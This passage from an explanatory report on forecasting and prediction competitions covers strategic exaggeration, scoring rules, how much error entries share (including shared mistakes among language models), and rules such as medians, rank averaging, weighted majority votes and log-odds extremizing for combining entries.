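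*The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer, 2013) analyses a contest in which each forecaster has one signal that everyone shares and one private signal, and the closest forecast wins. In equilibrium, when nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, the forecasters exaggerate their private information. The average of these forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones. If the private signals are highly correlated, the forecasters choose their exaggeration partly at random, but their average is still more accurate than the honest average.

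This analysis covers one question with one prize and assumes the contestants work out the best strategy. With many questions, a strong forecaster can have the opposite incentive. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) shows that someone who is far ahead may gain by moving towards the others, however many questions there are.

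Suppose one contestant knows that each event in a long series has a 90% chance of happening, while the others know nothing and answer 50%. Under the Brier score, honest answers of 90% win if more than 70% of the events happen. Answers of 70% have a worse expected score, but they win if more than 60% of the events happen. The contestant is therefore more likely to win by answering 70%, but the organiser's average then contains less of what the contestant knows.

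Weak forecasters have a reason to exaggerate, because extreme answers improve their chance of winning by luck. Monroe and colleagues cite real contests whose winners reported more extreme probabilities for this purpose. A contestant who knows nothing and answers 0% or 100% contributes only noise, unlike forecasters with private signals. Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will answer almost honestly if each is unsure enough about the other's answers and neither expects to be far ahead. These conditions may hold in contests with few questions or noisy scores.

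### Rules that reward honest answers

The benefit to the average does not justify encouraging exaggeration in general. People may also want to use the individual forecasts, whose error variance in the example is 0.50 if everyone is honest but 0.82 if forecasters use the weights that are ideal for the average. An organiser who knows the public figure could also correct the honest average directly by multiplying it by 1.8 and subtracting 0.8 times the public figure, which gives all ten measurements a weight of 0.1. This requires knowing how much evidence the forecasters share, but exaggeration doesn't guarantee the right weights either.

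Researchers have proposed contest rules that encourage honest answers. One, called Event Lotteries Forecasting, holds a lottery for each event and makes honesty the best strategy. Another adds random noise when selecting the winner, which makes almost honest answers the best ones. Both add enough chance that a contestant gains little from taking extra risks and loses more from a worse expected score.

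Randomness also makes it harder to identify the best forecaster. With the lotteries, the number of events needed grows roughly as n log n for n contestants, compared with log n under the usual rules if everyone is honest. The noise-based rule matches the usual rate. As far as Srinivasan and colleagues know, no significant competition has used either method, partly because organisers do not want to choose winners by chance.

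Their own proposal, WOMAC ("Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd"), uses no lottery. It scores each contestant against a combination of the other contestants' answers instead of the actual outcomes. For each question, the organiser finds the combination that best fits the outcomes of the other questions. A simpler version uses the average of the most accurate contestants' answers.

WOMAC reduces the role of luck. Suppose an event with a 5% chance happens. The usual rules would give a sensible forecast of 6% a terrible score and a reckless forecast of 90% an excellent one. If the best combination of the other forecasts is 4%, WOMAC gives the sensible forecast a good score. On real forecasting data, contestants' WOMAC scores predicted their results on further questions better than their usual scores did.

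Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty can be an equilibrium if contestants are scored against the true probabilities. They do not prove it for WOMAC, which can only estimate those probabilities. Their model also assumes that forecasters' errors are independent given the truth, which is doubtful in most contests. If all but one contestant make the same mistake, the reference answer may contain that mistake and penalise the one who avoided it.

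### A contest that built its ensemble as it ran

Contestants sometimes combine their work without the organiser's help. In the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, one of the two teams that tied for first was a merger of 23 earlier teams, according to Tausczik and Wang. In *Diversified Ensembling*, Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2024) tested a contest whose rules combine the teams' work by having them compete to improve a joint model.

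The contestants, 139 university students in about 45 teams, had to predict people's incomes from census data with 485,906 records and 21 characteristics such as age and education. The course staff supplied an initial joint model. To change it, a team had to submit a description of a group of people and a new model for that group. The system accepted the submission if the new model reduced the error on hidden validation data by enough, given the size of the group. The joint model then used the team's predictions for people in that group and kept its previous predictions for everyone else.

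Groups could overlap, so an improvement for one might increase the error for another. If this happened, the system restored the best earlier version for the group whose error had increased. Teams earned points in proportion to the reduction in overall error. Each team's submissions also went into a separate model, and a leaderboard ranked these models.

The joint model incorporated twenty changes from eleven teams. Its final mean squared error was 17,010.49, only about 0.01% lower than the 17,012.32 of the best team's own model. Globus-Harris and colleagues say that one contest does not allow statistical conclusions.

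Despite the small margin, combining the teams' models differently might have reduced the error further. The top five teams' models had errors close in size to the joint model's but often made substantially different predictions. For two entries, diversity is a quarter of the mean squared difference between their answers. By the identity, a simple average of the joint model and the best team's model would have beaten both if their predictions typically differed by more than about 1.5% of the size of a typical error. The contest's rule replaced one model's predictions with another's within each group instead of averaging them, so their errors could not cancel.

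The teams were not independent, because they all saw the joint model's training predictions and tried to correct its mistakes. This dependence is deliberate, as it is in boosting. The design also favours teams that start early, while there are still easy mistakes to correct, and one team made the first seven changes. Another team submitted 3,137 of the 6,914 proposals automatically and blocked the queue for everyone else. The organisers recommend a daily limit on proposals and larger rewards for late improvements.

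### Measuring how much error the entries share

Once the true answers are available, an organiser can measure shared error in a few steps. This takes only the entries and the answers, so the organiser can also use data from an earlier round of the same contest.

1. For each entry, subtract the true value from the answer in every case. If answers are simply right or wrong, record 0 for right and 1 for wrong.
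2. For every pair of entries, calculate the correlation between their errors across all cases.
3. Group the entries whose errors are most strongly correlated, and check whether they share a method, a public notebook or a data source.
4. Average the correlations over all pairs to get ρ, and calculate the effective number of entries, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The first step is essential because the answers alone can be misleading. Two excellent entries will have highly correlated answers simply because both are close to the truth. The DREAM5 clusters came from the submitted lists, so they mix shared knowledge with shared mistakes.

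The effective number is how many entries with uncorrelated errors would produce an average as accurate as that of the actual N entries. It follows from the variance formula for equally accurate entries, and adding more entries cannot raise it above 1/ρ.

| Error correlation ρ | 5 entries | 20 entries | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
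| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Twenty entries with an error correlation of 0.6 therefore count as only about 1.6.

Grouping the entries shows where the correlation comes from. Suppose that four of six equally accurate entries use the same public notebook and have error correlations of 0.9 with one another, while all other pairs have a correlation of 0.3. The average correlation is 0.54, so the six entries count as about 1.6 independent entries. If the organiser keeps only one of the four similar entries, the remaining three count as about 1.9. The average of the entries becomes more accurate even with half of them removed, because the notebook's share of the weight falls from two thirds to one third.

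A standard correlation coefficient leaves out any constant bias because it subtracts each entry's mean error first. If all entries may be too high or too low on average, the organiser should use the version for biased entries given earlier. The effective number also doesn't measure accuracy. Adding random noise to every entry lowers the correlation and raises the effective number, but makes the average less accurate. The formula is only approximate if the entries differ greatly in accuracy. It applies to averages under squared error, so it is only a rough guide for votes.

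### How often AI models make the same mistake

Many contestants now use AI models from a few companies, so it matters how similar these models' errors are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares answers from over 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. It measures how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have given 33%. On another, with 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. Combining only the highest-ranked models therefore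 tends to bring together those with the most similar mistakes.

Entrants can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are much more tempting than others. Even people who had never met might often choose the same one. Shared errors affect a majority vote in the same way whatever their cause.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors affect a majority vote. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of questions, but this does not show that together they knew nearly all the answers, because if each question had four options, at least one of fifteen random guessers would be right about 98.7% of the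 time.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the whole measuring procedure to nine models from seven developers. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent votes. A check that does not assume equal correlations between all pairs of models gave 2.16.

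Hard items alone could produce such a correlation, since all models are more likely to fail on them. Kohli therefore shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, judged by how much the people had disagreed. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty measured this way explains only a small part of the original correlation. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their votes were independent.

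| Set of items | Majority vote of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Kohli estimates that independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94% on the first set. Identifying the best model from the same answers favours it slightly, but not enough to explain a lead of 6.5 points.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro compares this correlation with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical between human forecasters and concludes that the models behave like a single oracle with some noise.

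That conclusion may be too strong. The error in such a forecast is the probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1 and the same for all forecasters. Two people who answered 50% to everything would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. The correlation of 0.77 does mean that averaging these forecasts improves the Brier score very little, but it does not measure how much common misconceptions contribute.

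Numerical estimates avoid this difficulty. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small models to questions that call for a rough estimate. They measured errors in powers of ten. Two answers from the same model to the same question had an error correlation of 0.91, so thirty such answers count as only 1.1 independent ones. The correlation between different models was 0.59, and thirty answers with that correlation count as 1.65 independent ones.

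Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. Combining answers from five models of similar accuracy worked better, giving an error 6.6% lower than averaging each model's answers separately. But none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than the most accurate model. When models saw one another's answers and revised their own over three rounds, the spread of their answers fell by 93%, while the error they shared hardly changed. The students in Zurich had converged in much the same way.

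Choosing models for their differences can help a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares groups of models selected for diversity with otherwise similar groups. On seven sets of questions, majority votes gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100 for the diverse groups and 15.4 for the others when both answered the same number of questions. There was no clear difference when at least four of the five models had to agree.

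Developers have replaced many of the models in these studies, so the exact correlations may not apply to current ones. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, which gives little reason to expect better models to be more independent.

### When teams build on the same models

If many teams use the same AI model, the number of teams is a poor guide to how much independent information their entries contain. Fortuna and Bertalanič's correlations of 0.91 within a model and 0.59 between models allow a rough estimate of that amount.

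| Entries | Effective number |
|---|---|
| 20 teams, all using one model | 1.10 |
| 4 teams, each using a different model | 1.44 |
| 20 teams, divided equally among four models | 1.48 |
| 20 teams, each using a different model | 1.64 |

Once there is one team for each of the four models, sixteen more teams add almost nothing. Real teams would probably do better because they add their own data, tools and checks. But superficial changes are not enough. When Fortuna and Bertalanič made the models' answers more random, the error of the average changed by about 1% at most.

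AI can also make human entries more alike if people consult the same models before they answer. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the answers AI models would have given, but no more than expected from people moving towards the truth as news came in. The study is weak evidence that human crowds remain unaffected, because it had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and its second measurement came from early 2023, when far fewer people used such models.

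An organiser can ask every team which AI model and which public code it used. Before the correct answers are known, these disclosures may be the best available warning of shared errors.

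## Rules for combining numbers, rankings, votes and probabilities

An organiser needs a rule for combining the entries into one answer. The simple average works for sales figures but not for yes-or-no votes, and on a map it can give a location that no team chose. The right rule depends on the type of answer, how entries are scored and, for probabilities, how much evidence the teams share.

### Numbers

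Suppose five teams estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. The table applies four rules, first to their original answers and then to the same answers after one or two teams misplace a decimal point. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest answers before averaging. The winsorized mean replaces each with the nearest remaining answer.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Winsorized mean |
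|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92, 97, 99, 104, 108 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100.2 |
| 92, 97, 99, 104, 1,080 | 294.4 | 99 | 100 | 100.2 |
| 92, 97, 99, 1,040, 1,080 | 481.6 | 99 | 412 | 474.6 |

With five entries, a single wildly wrong one ruins the mean, because a fifth of its error goes into the result however large that error is. Dropping the highest and lowest answers before averaging protects against one such entry, but not against two that are both too high or both too low. The median would fail only if a third team made an error in the same direction.

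The median protects against wild entries, but it can be less accurate than the mean when there are none. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the median of many entries has about 57% more error variance than their mean, so the median of 100 entries is roughly as accurate as the mean of 64. When large errors are more common, the median can be more accurate. Under the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal distribution, the median of many entries has half the mean's error variance.

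The median can also do worse than the average member under squared error, which the mean never does. Suppose three teams answer 0, two answer 10 and the truth is 10. The median is 0 despite the two correct answers, so its squared error is 100, compared with 60 for the average member and 36 for the mean. The mean was also closer than the median in Galton's contest.

Studies of real forecasts disagree on whether the mean or the median is better. *Forecast combinations* cites one that found no significant difference, one that favoured the mean and others that recommended the median. It describes trimmed and winsorized means as appealing when forecasts vary a lot. An organiser who can check the entries for obvious slips loses little by using the mean, but one who has to publish automatically every week has good reason to prefer the median or a trimmed mean. If the answers differ by factors of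 ten, as some did in the Zurich experiment, averaging their logarithms is better.

Another problem with medians is that, unlike means, they may not add up to the required total when an answer has several parts. Suppose three teams divide 100% among three outcomes as 60, 20 and 20; 20, 60 and 20; and 20, 20 and 60. The median for every outcome is 20%, so the medians add up to only 60% and the organiser has to rescale them.

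### Rankings and confidence scores

In some contests teams submit a ranked list, and in others they submit confidence scores on any scale they choose. When the scales differ, averaging the raw scores gives the most influence to the team with the largest numbers. In the next example, two teams score four genes from 0 to 1 and a third team scores them from 0 to 1,000.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 | Mean score | Ranks | Average rank |
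|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 300 | 100.6 | 1, 2, 2 | 1.67 |
| Gene B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 200 | 67.2 | 2, 1, 3 | 2.00 |
| Gene C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 900 | 300.3 | 3, 3, 1 | 2.33 |
| Gene D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 100 | 33.4 | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |

The mean score reproduces team 3's order, with gene C first. The average rank puts gene A first, because every team placed it first or second. The DREAM5 organisers used the average rank, which requires neither a common scale nor any true answers.

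Ranks discard the size of the gaps between items, so a team cannot show that it is almost certain about one gene and indifferent about the rest. When ranks are averaged, the order of two items can also depend on where teams place other items. Suppose two teams rank A first and B second, while a third ranks B first and A last. If A and B are the only items, A has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. If there are eight more items and the third team puts them all between B and A, A's average rank becomes 4 and B moves ahead with 1.67. The median rank would keep A ahead in both cases.

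Entries that are worse than random also make average ranks less accurate. A random list only adds noise, but a list in reverse order cancels a good one. If three of eight equally informative lists are reversed, the average keeps the signal of two lists and the noise of eight. In *Wisdom of the crowd from unsupervised dimension reduction*, Wang and Michoel (2017) used data from DREAM2, where teams had scored 200 genes by how likely a protein called BCL6 was to control them. They converted the scores of eight teams to ranks and found that neither the mean nor the median could correct for the worse-than-random entries.

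Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, worked better. It finds the weighted sum of the entries that captures as much of their shared variation as possible. An entry that tends to contradict the others gets a negative weight, which reverses its scores. On the DREAM2 data, this combination beat every team, as well as two established methods that could use only yes-or-no versions of the same answers. This suggests that organisers should collect confidence scores if they can.

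The method does not determine which end of its ranking is the top. To resolve this, Wang and Michoel suggest assuming that more than half of the entries are better than random. Strongly correlated errors, which they did not examine, are a more serious problem because entries that share a mistake look just like entries that agree on the truth.

### Positions and shapes

Averaging positions can fail even when most teams are right. If five teams place something at 10, 11, 12, 50 and 51 along a line, the mean is 26.8, which is far from every answer. The mean may still be a sensible hedge if entries are scored by squared distance, but not if the score rewards only near hits.

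The organisers of a 2018 DREAM contest had to deal with this. Tanevski, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Gene selection for optimal prediction of cell position in tissues*, describe how teams used gene activity to work out where in a fruit-fly embryo each of 1,297 cells had come from. For every cell, a team named the ten most likely of 3,039 positions. The organisers combined the ten best teams with k-means clustering, which sorts points into k groups so that each point lies close to the centre of its group. They treated each cell as follows:

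1. Pool the positions that the ten teams named.
2. Sort them into groups by distance, increasing k until extra groups hardly improve the fit.
3. Calculate how often, on average, the teams named the positions in each group, and keep the group with the highest figure.
4. Rank the positions in that group by how many teams named them, and submit the top ten.

In the one-dimensional example, such a rule would choose among 10, 11 and 12 and ignore the other two answers. Because it commits to one group, it is weak when the teams divide almost evenly between two distant places. A single team can then decide which place is chosen, and the combined entry may be completely wrong.

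The contest had three parts, in which teams could use 60, 40 or 20 genes. The table gives the best teams' score first and the combined entry's second. Higher is better on all three measures.

| Genes allowed | Match in gene activity | Accuracy of position | Reconstruction of gene patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.76, 0.73 | 2.52, 2.16 | 0.59, 0.62 |
| 40 | 0.69, 0.70 | 1.16, 1.84 | 0.67, 0.65 |
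| 20 | 0.65, 0.68 | 0.88, 1.42 | 0.79, 0.71 |

Tanevski and colleagues report that the combination beat the individual teams. This is true of its average rank across the three measures, but on the separate measures it trailed in four of the nine comparisons. They attribute its success to the match in gene activity and the accuracy of position, but with 60 genes it trailed on both. Its clearest advantage was in position when the teams had fewer genes. A program that used all 84 available genes produced the reference positions, so the scores measure agreement with that program.

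To combine shapes marked in an image, the organiser can hold a separate vote on each pixel, as in the consensus vote for stroke lesions. Suppose three programs mark a lesion along one row, at pixels 1 to 6, 2 to 7 and 3 to 8. At least two programs marked each of pixels 2 to 7, so the majority vote gives the second program's outline. When shapes overlap like this, the vote places each edge at the median of the programs' positions.

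Small shapes can disappear when programs vote on each pixel separately. If three programs mark pixels 1 to 2, 3 to 4 and 5 to 6 respectively, they have all found a lesion in roughly the same place, but no pixel has two votes, so the combined image is blank. It would help to match nearby marks before counting votes, as the organisers of the tumour contest did with deletions.

### Equal votes

The mathematics of majority voting goes back to the jury theorem that the French philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its assumptions. There are two alternatives, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing the correct one, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises as the (odd) number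 of voters increases, and it approaches 1 as the group grows without limit.

| Accuracy of each voter | 3 voters | 5 voters | 11 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.247 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.753 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.922 |

Adding two voters to an odd-sized group can change the result only if the existing majority leads by one vote and both newcomers oppose it. When the lead is one vote, the majority is right with probability p, so the newcomers correct a wrong majority with probability (1 − p)p² and overturn a right one with probability p(1 − p)². The first probability is larger if p is above one half, so more voters make the majority more accurate. The reverse holds if p is below one half.

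An organiser can also say how reliable a particular result is. If the two alternatives were equally likely beforehand and the majority leads by d votes, it is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ)

Once the votes are counted, the chance that the majority is right depends on its lead, not on the number of voters. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 split, the same as when two such advisers agree.

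The assumption that every voter is better than chance needs evidence. In *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Romaniega Sancho (2021) considers voters about whom nothing is known, so each voter's accuracy is as likely to be below one half as above it. If these accuracies are drawn independently, there is zero probability that the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 as voters are added. In a competition, earlier scores can often provide evidence of how accurate the entrants are.

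### Unequal votes

If voters differ in accuracy, a majority can be worse than its best member. Take three independent voters, one who is right 90% of the time and two who are right 60% of the time. The majority is right if the best voter is right and at least one of the others agrees, or if the best voter is wrong and both others are right:

0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.792

The two weaker voters have reduced the accuracy from 90% to 79%, although both are better than chance.

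The solution is to weight the votes. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. A voter with accuracy p is p/(1 − p) times as likely to say yes when yes is correct as when no is correct. For independent voters, these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. The organiser should therefore give each voter the weight

w = ln(p/(1 − p))

and choose the side with the larger total. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *Are Two Better than One?*, credit this result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982) and to Shapley and Grofman (1984).

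| Accuracy p | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight ln(p/(1 − p)) | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

A voter who is only guessing has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so that vote counts for the other side.

The best voter should decide alone if their weight is larger than the combined weight of all the others. For example, voters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 have weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the first voter should decide alone. It takes six voters with an accuracy of 0.6, or three with an accuracy of 0.7, to outweigh one with an accuracy of 0.9.

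Now take one voter at 0.9 and four at 0.7, all independent. A simple majority is right with probability 0.890, slightly less than the best voter's 0.900. The four weaker voters have a combined weight of 3.39, so the best voter should not decide alone. Three of them together have 2.54, which is not enough against the best voter and the remaining one, who have 3.04. The weighted rule is therefore to follow the best voter unless all four others disagree. It is right if the best voter is right and the others are not all wrong, or if the best voter is wrong and the others are all right:

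0.9 × (1 − 0.3⁴) + 0.1 × 0.7⁴ = 0.917

The whole gain comes from the roughly 3% of cases in which the other four voters all oppose the best one. They are right in 77% of those cases.

In an example from Romaniega Sancho, two experts are each right with probability 0.9 and three weaker voters are each right with probability 0.6. A simple majority of the five is right with probability 0.877, which is worse than one expert alone, but a weighted vote is right with probability 0.927. In the weighted vote, the weaker voters never overrule the experts when the experts agree, but they break the tie when the experts disagree.

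The weights do not have to be exact. With one voter at 0.9 and four at 0.7, the result is the same whenever the best voter's weight is between two and four times each other voter's weight. This tolerance helps because organisers have to estimate the accuracies. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) points out that the original theorem assumes they are known. Learning weights from past scores introduces errors, which the next section covers.

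### What correlation does to a vote

All these figures assume independent voters, but even voters who never communicate may rely on the same evidence. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that shared evidence is normal in courtrooms and many expert panels, and that it prevents the majority's chance of being right from approaching certainty.

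Suppose the evidence is clear on five questions out of six, where each voter is right 80% of the time, and misleading on the sixth, where each is right only 20% of the time. Each voter is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority vote of eleven fully independent voters who are each right 70% of the time would be correct 92.2% of the time, but a majority vote of eleven of these voters is correct only 82.6% of the time. Adding more voters cannot raise this above 83.3%, the share of questions with clear evidence.

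Copying has a similar effect. In a standard model, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges alone. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that if the leader and the voters are equally accurate, the correlation between any two votes is the square of the copying probability. The table applies this to the earlier five voters. The four with accuracy 0.7 may copy an outside leader of the same accuracy, while the voter with accuracy 0.9 remains independent. The weights are still those for independent votes.

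| Copying probability | Correlation among the four | Simple majority | Weighted vote | Best voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.890 | 0.917 | 0.900 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.857 | 0.910 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.807 | 0.888 | 0.900 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.749 | 0.843 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.900 |

At a correlation of 0.25, the weighted vote is already less accurate than the best voter. When the other four all disagree with the best voter, they are more likely to be repeating one mistake than to be right, so the best voter should decide alone. If the four always copy one another, they act as one voter with four votes, and even the weighted vote is only as accurate as they are. The correlation of 0.25 is lower than the average of 0.39 that Kohli found among nine language models.

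Large crowds can be even more sensitive to copying. When the leader is wrong, a voter who copies with probability π is right with probability 0.7(1 − π). This falls below one half once π exceeds 2/7, which corresponds to a correlation between voters of only 0.08. A huge crowd is almost always right below this limit, but above it the crowd repeats every mistake the leader makes and is right only 70% of the time.

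### Averaging probabilities

A probability contains more information than a vote because it also shows how sure the forecaster is. In a separate paper, Dietrich shows that a rule like the optimal weighted vote also works for degrees of belief, and that the organiser then doesn't have to estimate each person's accuracy separately.

Two common ways to average probabilities are to take their mean, or to convert each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), average those and convert the result back. The log-odds formula is the same as the one for the vote weights, and it makes very confident forecasts count for more. The mean of 50% and 99% is 74.5%, while averaging their log-odds gives 90.9%.

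That extra influence is useful if the confidence is justified, but otherwise it can make the combined forecast worse. A single forecast of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds and determines the average regardless of the other forecasts. An organiser who averages log-odds therefore has to cap extreme forecasts, which isn't necessary when averaging the probabilities directly.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each rule gives the correct probability. The mean is correct if each forecast applies to a different case and nobody knows which case is the real one. For example, if a claim is 30% likely to be true of Cambridge in England and 80% likely to be true of Cambridge in Massachusetts, and the question is equally likely to mean either, the correct probability is 55%.

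If two forecasters start from even odds and then see evidence that is independent given the true answer, the correct rule is to multiply their odds, p/(1 − p). Two forecasts of 80% have odds of 4 each, which multiply to 16, or a probability of 94%. Any average would stay at 80%. Averaging log-odds would be correct if both forecasters exaggerated by reporting twice the log-odds that their evidence justifies.

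Tammet and colleagues simulated these situations and evaluated the rules with the logarithmic score. The table shows each rule's average gain per question, in bits, over always answering 50%.

| Situation | Mean | Average log-odds | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one of the two forecasts applies | 0.060 | 0.058 | −0.025 |
| Separate evidence | 0.326 | 0.345 | 0.415 |
| Separate evidence, both forecasters exaggerate | 0.367 | 0.382 | 0.264 |

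The two kinds of average performed similarly throughout, and neither ever did worse than answering 50%. Multiplying the odds did much better than the averages in one situation but worse than answering 50% in another. With two forecasts, all three rules always give results on the same side of 50%, so an organiser who only counts correct yes-or-no answers cannot tell which rule is better.

### Pushing the average towards 0 or 1

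Between averaging and multiplying there is a whole family of rules:

combined log-odds = γ × average log-odds

With γ = 1, this is the plain average. With n forecasters, setting γ = n multiplies their odds together. Any γ above 1 pushes the result away from 50%, which forecasting researchers call extremizing.

An example in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that how far a combined probability should move beyond the forecasters' average depends on what they have seen. A coin's probability of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts have each seen one flip land heads, so each gives a probability of 2/3 that the next flip will land heads. If they saw the same flip, the right combined probability is also 2/3. If they saw different flips, their combined evidence is two heads, and the right probability is 3/4.

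Multiplying the odds would give 4/5, which is too high even for separate flips, because both flips are evidence about the same unknown bias. The difference grows with the number of experts. If ten experts have each seen a different flip land heads, the right answer is 11/12, or about 92%. Averaging still gives 67%, while multiplying the odds gives 99.9%.

Moving a combined probability too far towards 0% or 100% can hurt accuracy as much as not moving it at all. Suppose two well-calibrated forecasters both say 80%, and the organiser either keeps 80% or raises it to 94% by multiplying the odds. The table gives the expected Brier scores, where lower is better.

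| Evidence | Correct probability | Score for answering 80% | Score for answering 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for both | 80% | 0.160 | 0.180 |
| Separate | 94% | 0.075 | 0.055 |

Evidence from tournaments favours some extremizing. Tammet and colleagues cite two 2014 studies in which it improved scores, one by Baron and colleagues and one by Satopää and colleagues. It was also one of several statistical methods that helped the Good Judgment Project beat unweighted averaging. A median can do very well without it if the forecasters are good enough. The median of the project's elite forecasters was 35 to 72% more accurate than any other research team, according to a Good Judgment figure quoted in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021).

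*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) partly explains the tournament results. In its model, forecasters hold different and possibly overlapping pieces of information. If some know more than others, moving the average forecast slightly towards 0 or 1, which is called extremizing, is more likely to improve it than to harm it. But the best adjustment can take any value, so extremizing does not help on every question.

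Overconfident forecasts need less extremizing. If two forecasters have separate evidence but both report k times the justified log-odds, the correct γ is 2/k, which is below 1 when k is above 2. The overconfident M6 teams' forecasts therefore needed the opposite correction from the political forecasters'.

The organiser should also push the average forecast away from the base rate rather than away from 50%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) describes a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have evidence that rain is more likely than usual, so pushing away from 20% correctly raises the forecast, while pushing away from 50% would lower it. If two forecasters both say 30% on separate evidence, multiplying their odds and dividing once by the odds of the base rate gives 42%. An organiser with a record of similar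 questions can estimate the base rate from how often the event happened and choose γ by testing different values on the old forecasts.

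## Which entries to include and how much weight to give each

The result of combining entries depends on which ones the organiser includes and how much weight each one gets, whatever the combining rule. Past scores can guide both choices, but only if they reliably predict future accuracy.

### Adding entries from the top down

A DREAM challenge on acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the bone marrow, shows how much the choice of entries can matter. As *A Crowdsourcing Approach to Developing and Assessing Prediction Algorithms for AML Prognosis* describes, teams received clinical data and measurements of 231 proteins for 191 patients. The organisers hid the outcomes of other patients, and teams predicted these in three separate contests: whether a patient would respond to therapy, how long remission would last and how long the patient would survive.

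For response to therapy, the organisers averaged balanced accuracy and the AUROC, the probability that an entry ranks a randomly chosen patient who responded above a randomly chosen one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 on both. For remission and survival, they averaged two measures of how well the predicted times agreed with the actual ones. They then scored the average of the top two entries, the top three, and so on until every entry was included.

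| Contest | Entries | Winner's score | Combination ahead of the winner | Average of all entries against the winner | Average of all entries against the last entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to therapy | 31 | 0.79 | Top 3, by 0.04 | −0.11 | +0.25 |
| Remission | 15 | 0.71 | Top 5, by 0.02 | −0.04 | +0.24 |
| Survival | 17 | 0.74 | None | −0.08 | +0.25 |

Each time the organiser adds the next entry, some individual errors cancel, but the new entry is usually less accurate than those already included. Let r be the new entry's root mean squared error divided by that of the current average of k entries, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Adding the new entry with equal weight reduces the squared error if

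r² + 2kρr < 2k + 1

With k = 1, this is the earlier condition for two entries. As k grows, the condition approaches ρr < 1, so an entry whose typical error is twice that of a large average can still improve the average if the correlation is below 0.5.

The next table applies this to 15 unbiased entries and shows the mean squared error of the top-k average. The winner's errors have a standard deviation of 1, and each later entry's standard deviation is 0.1 larger than the one before. In the last column, the runner-up starts at 1.5 instead of 1.1.

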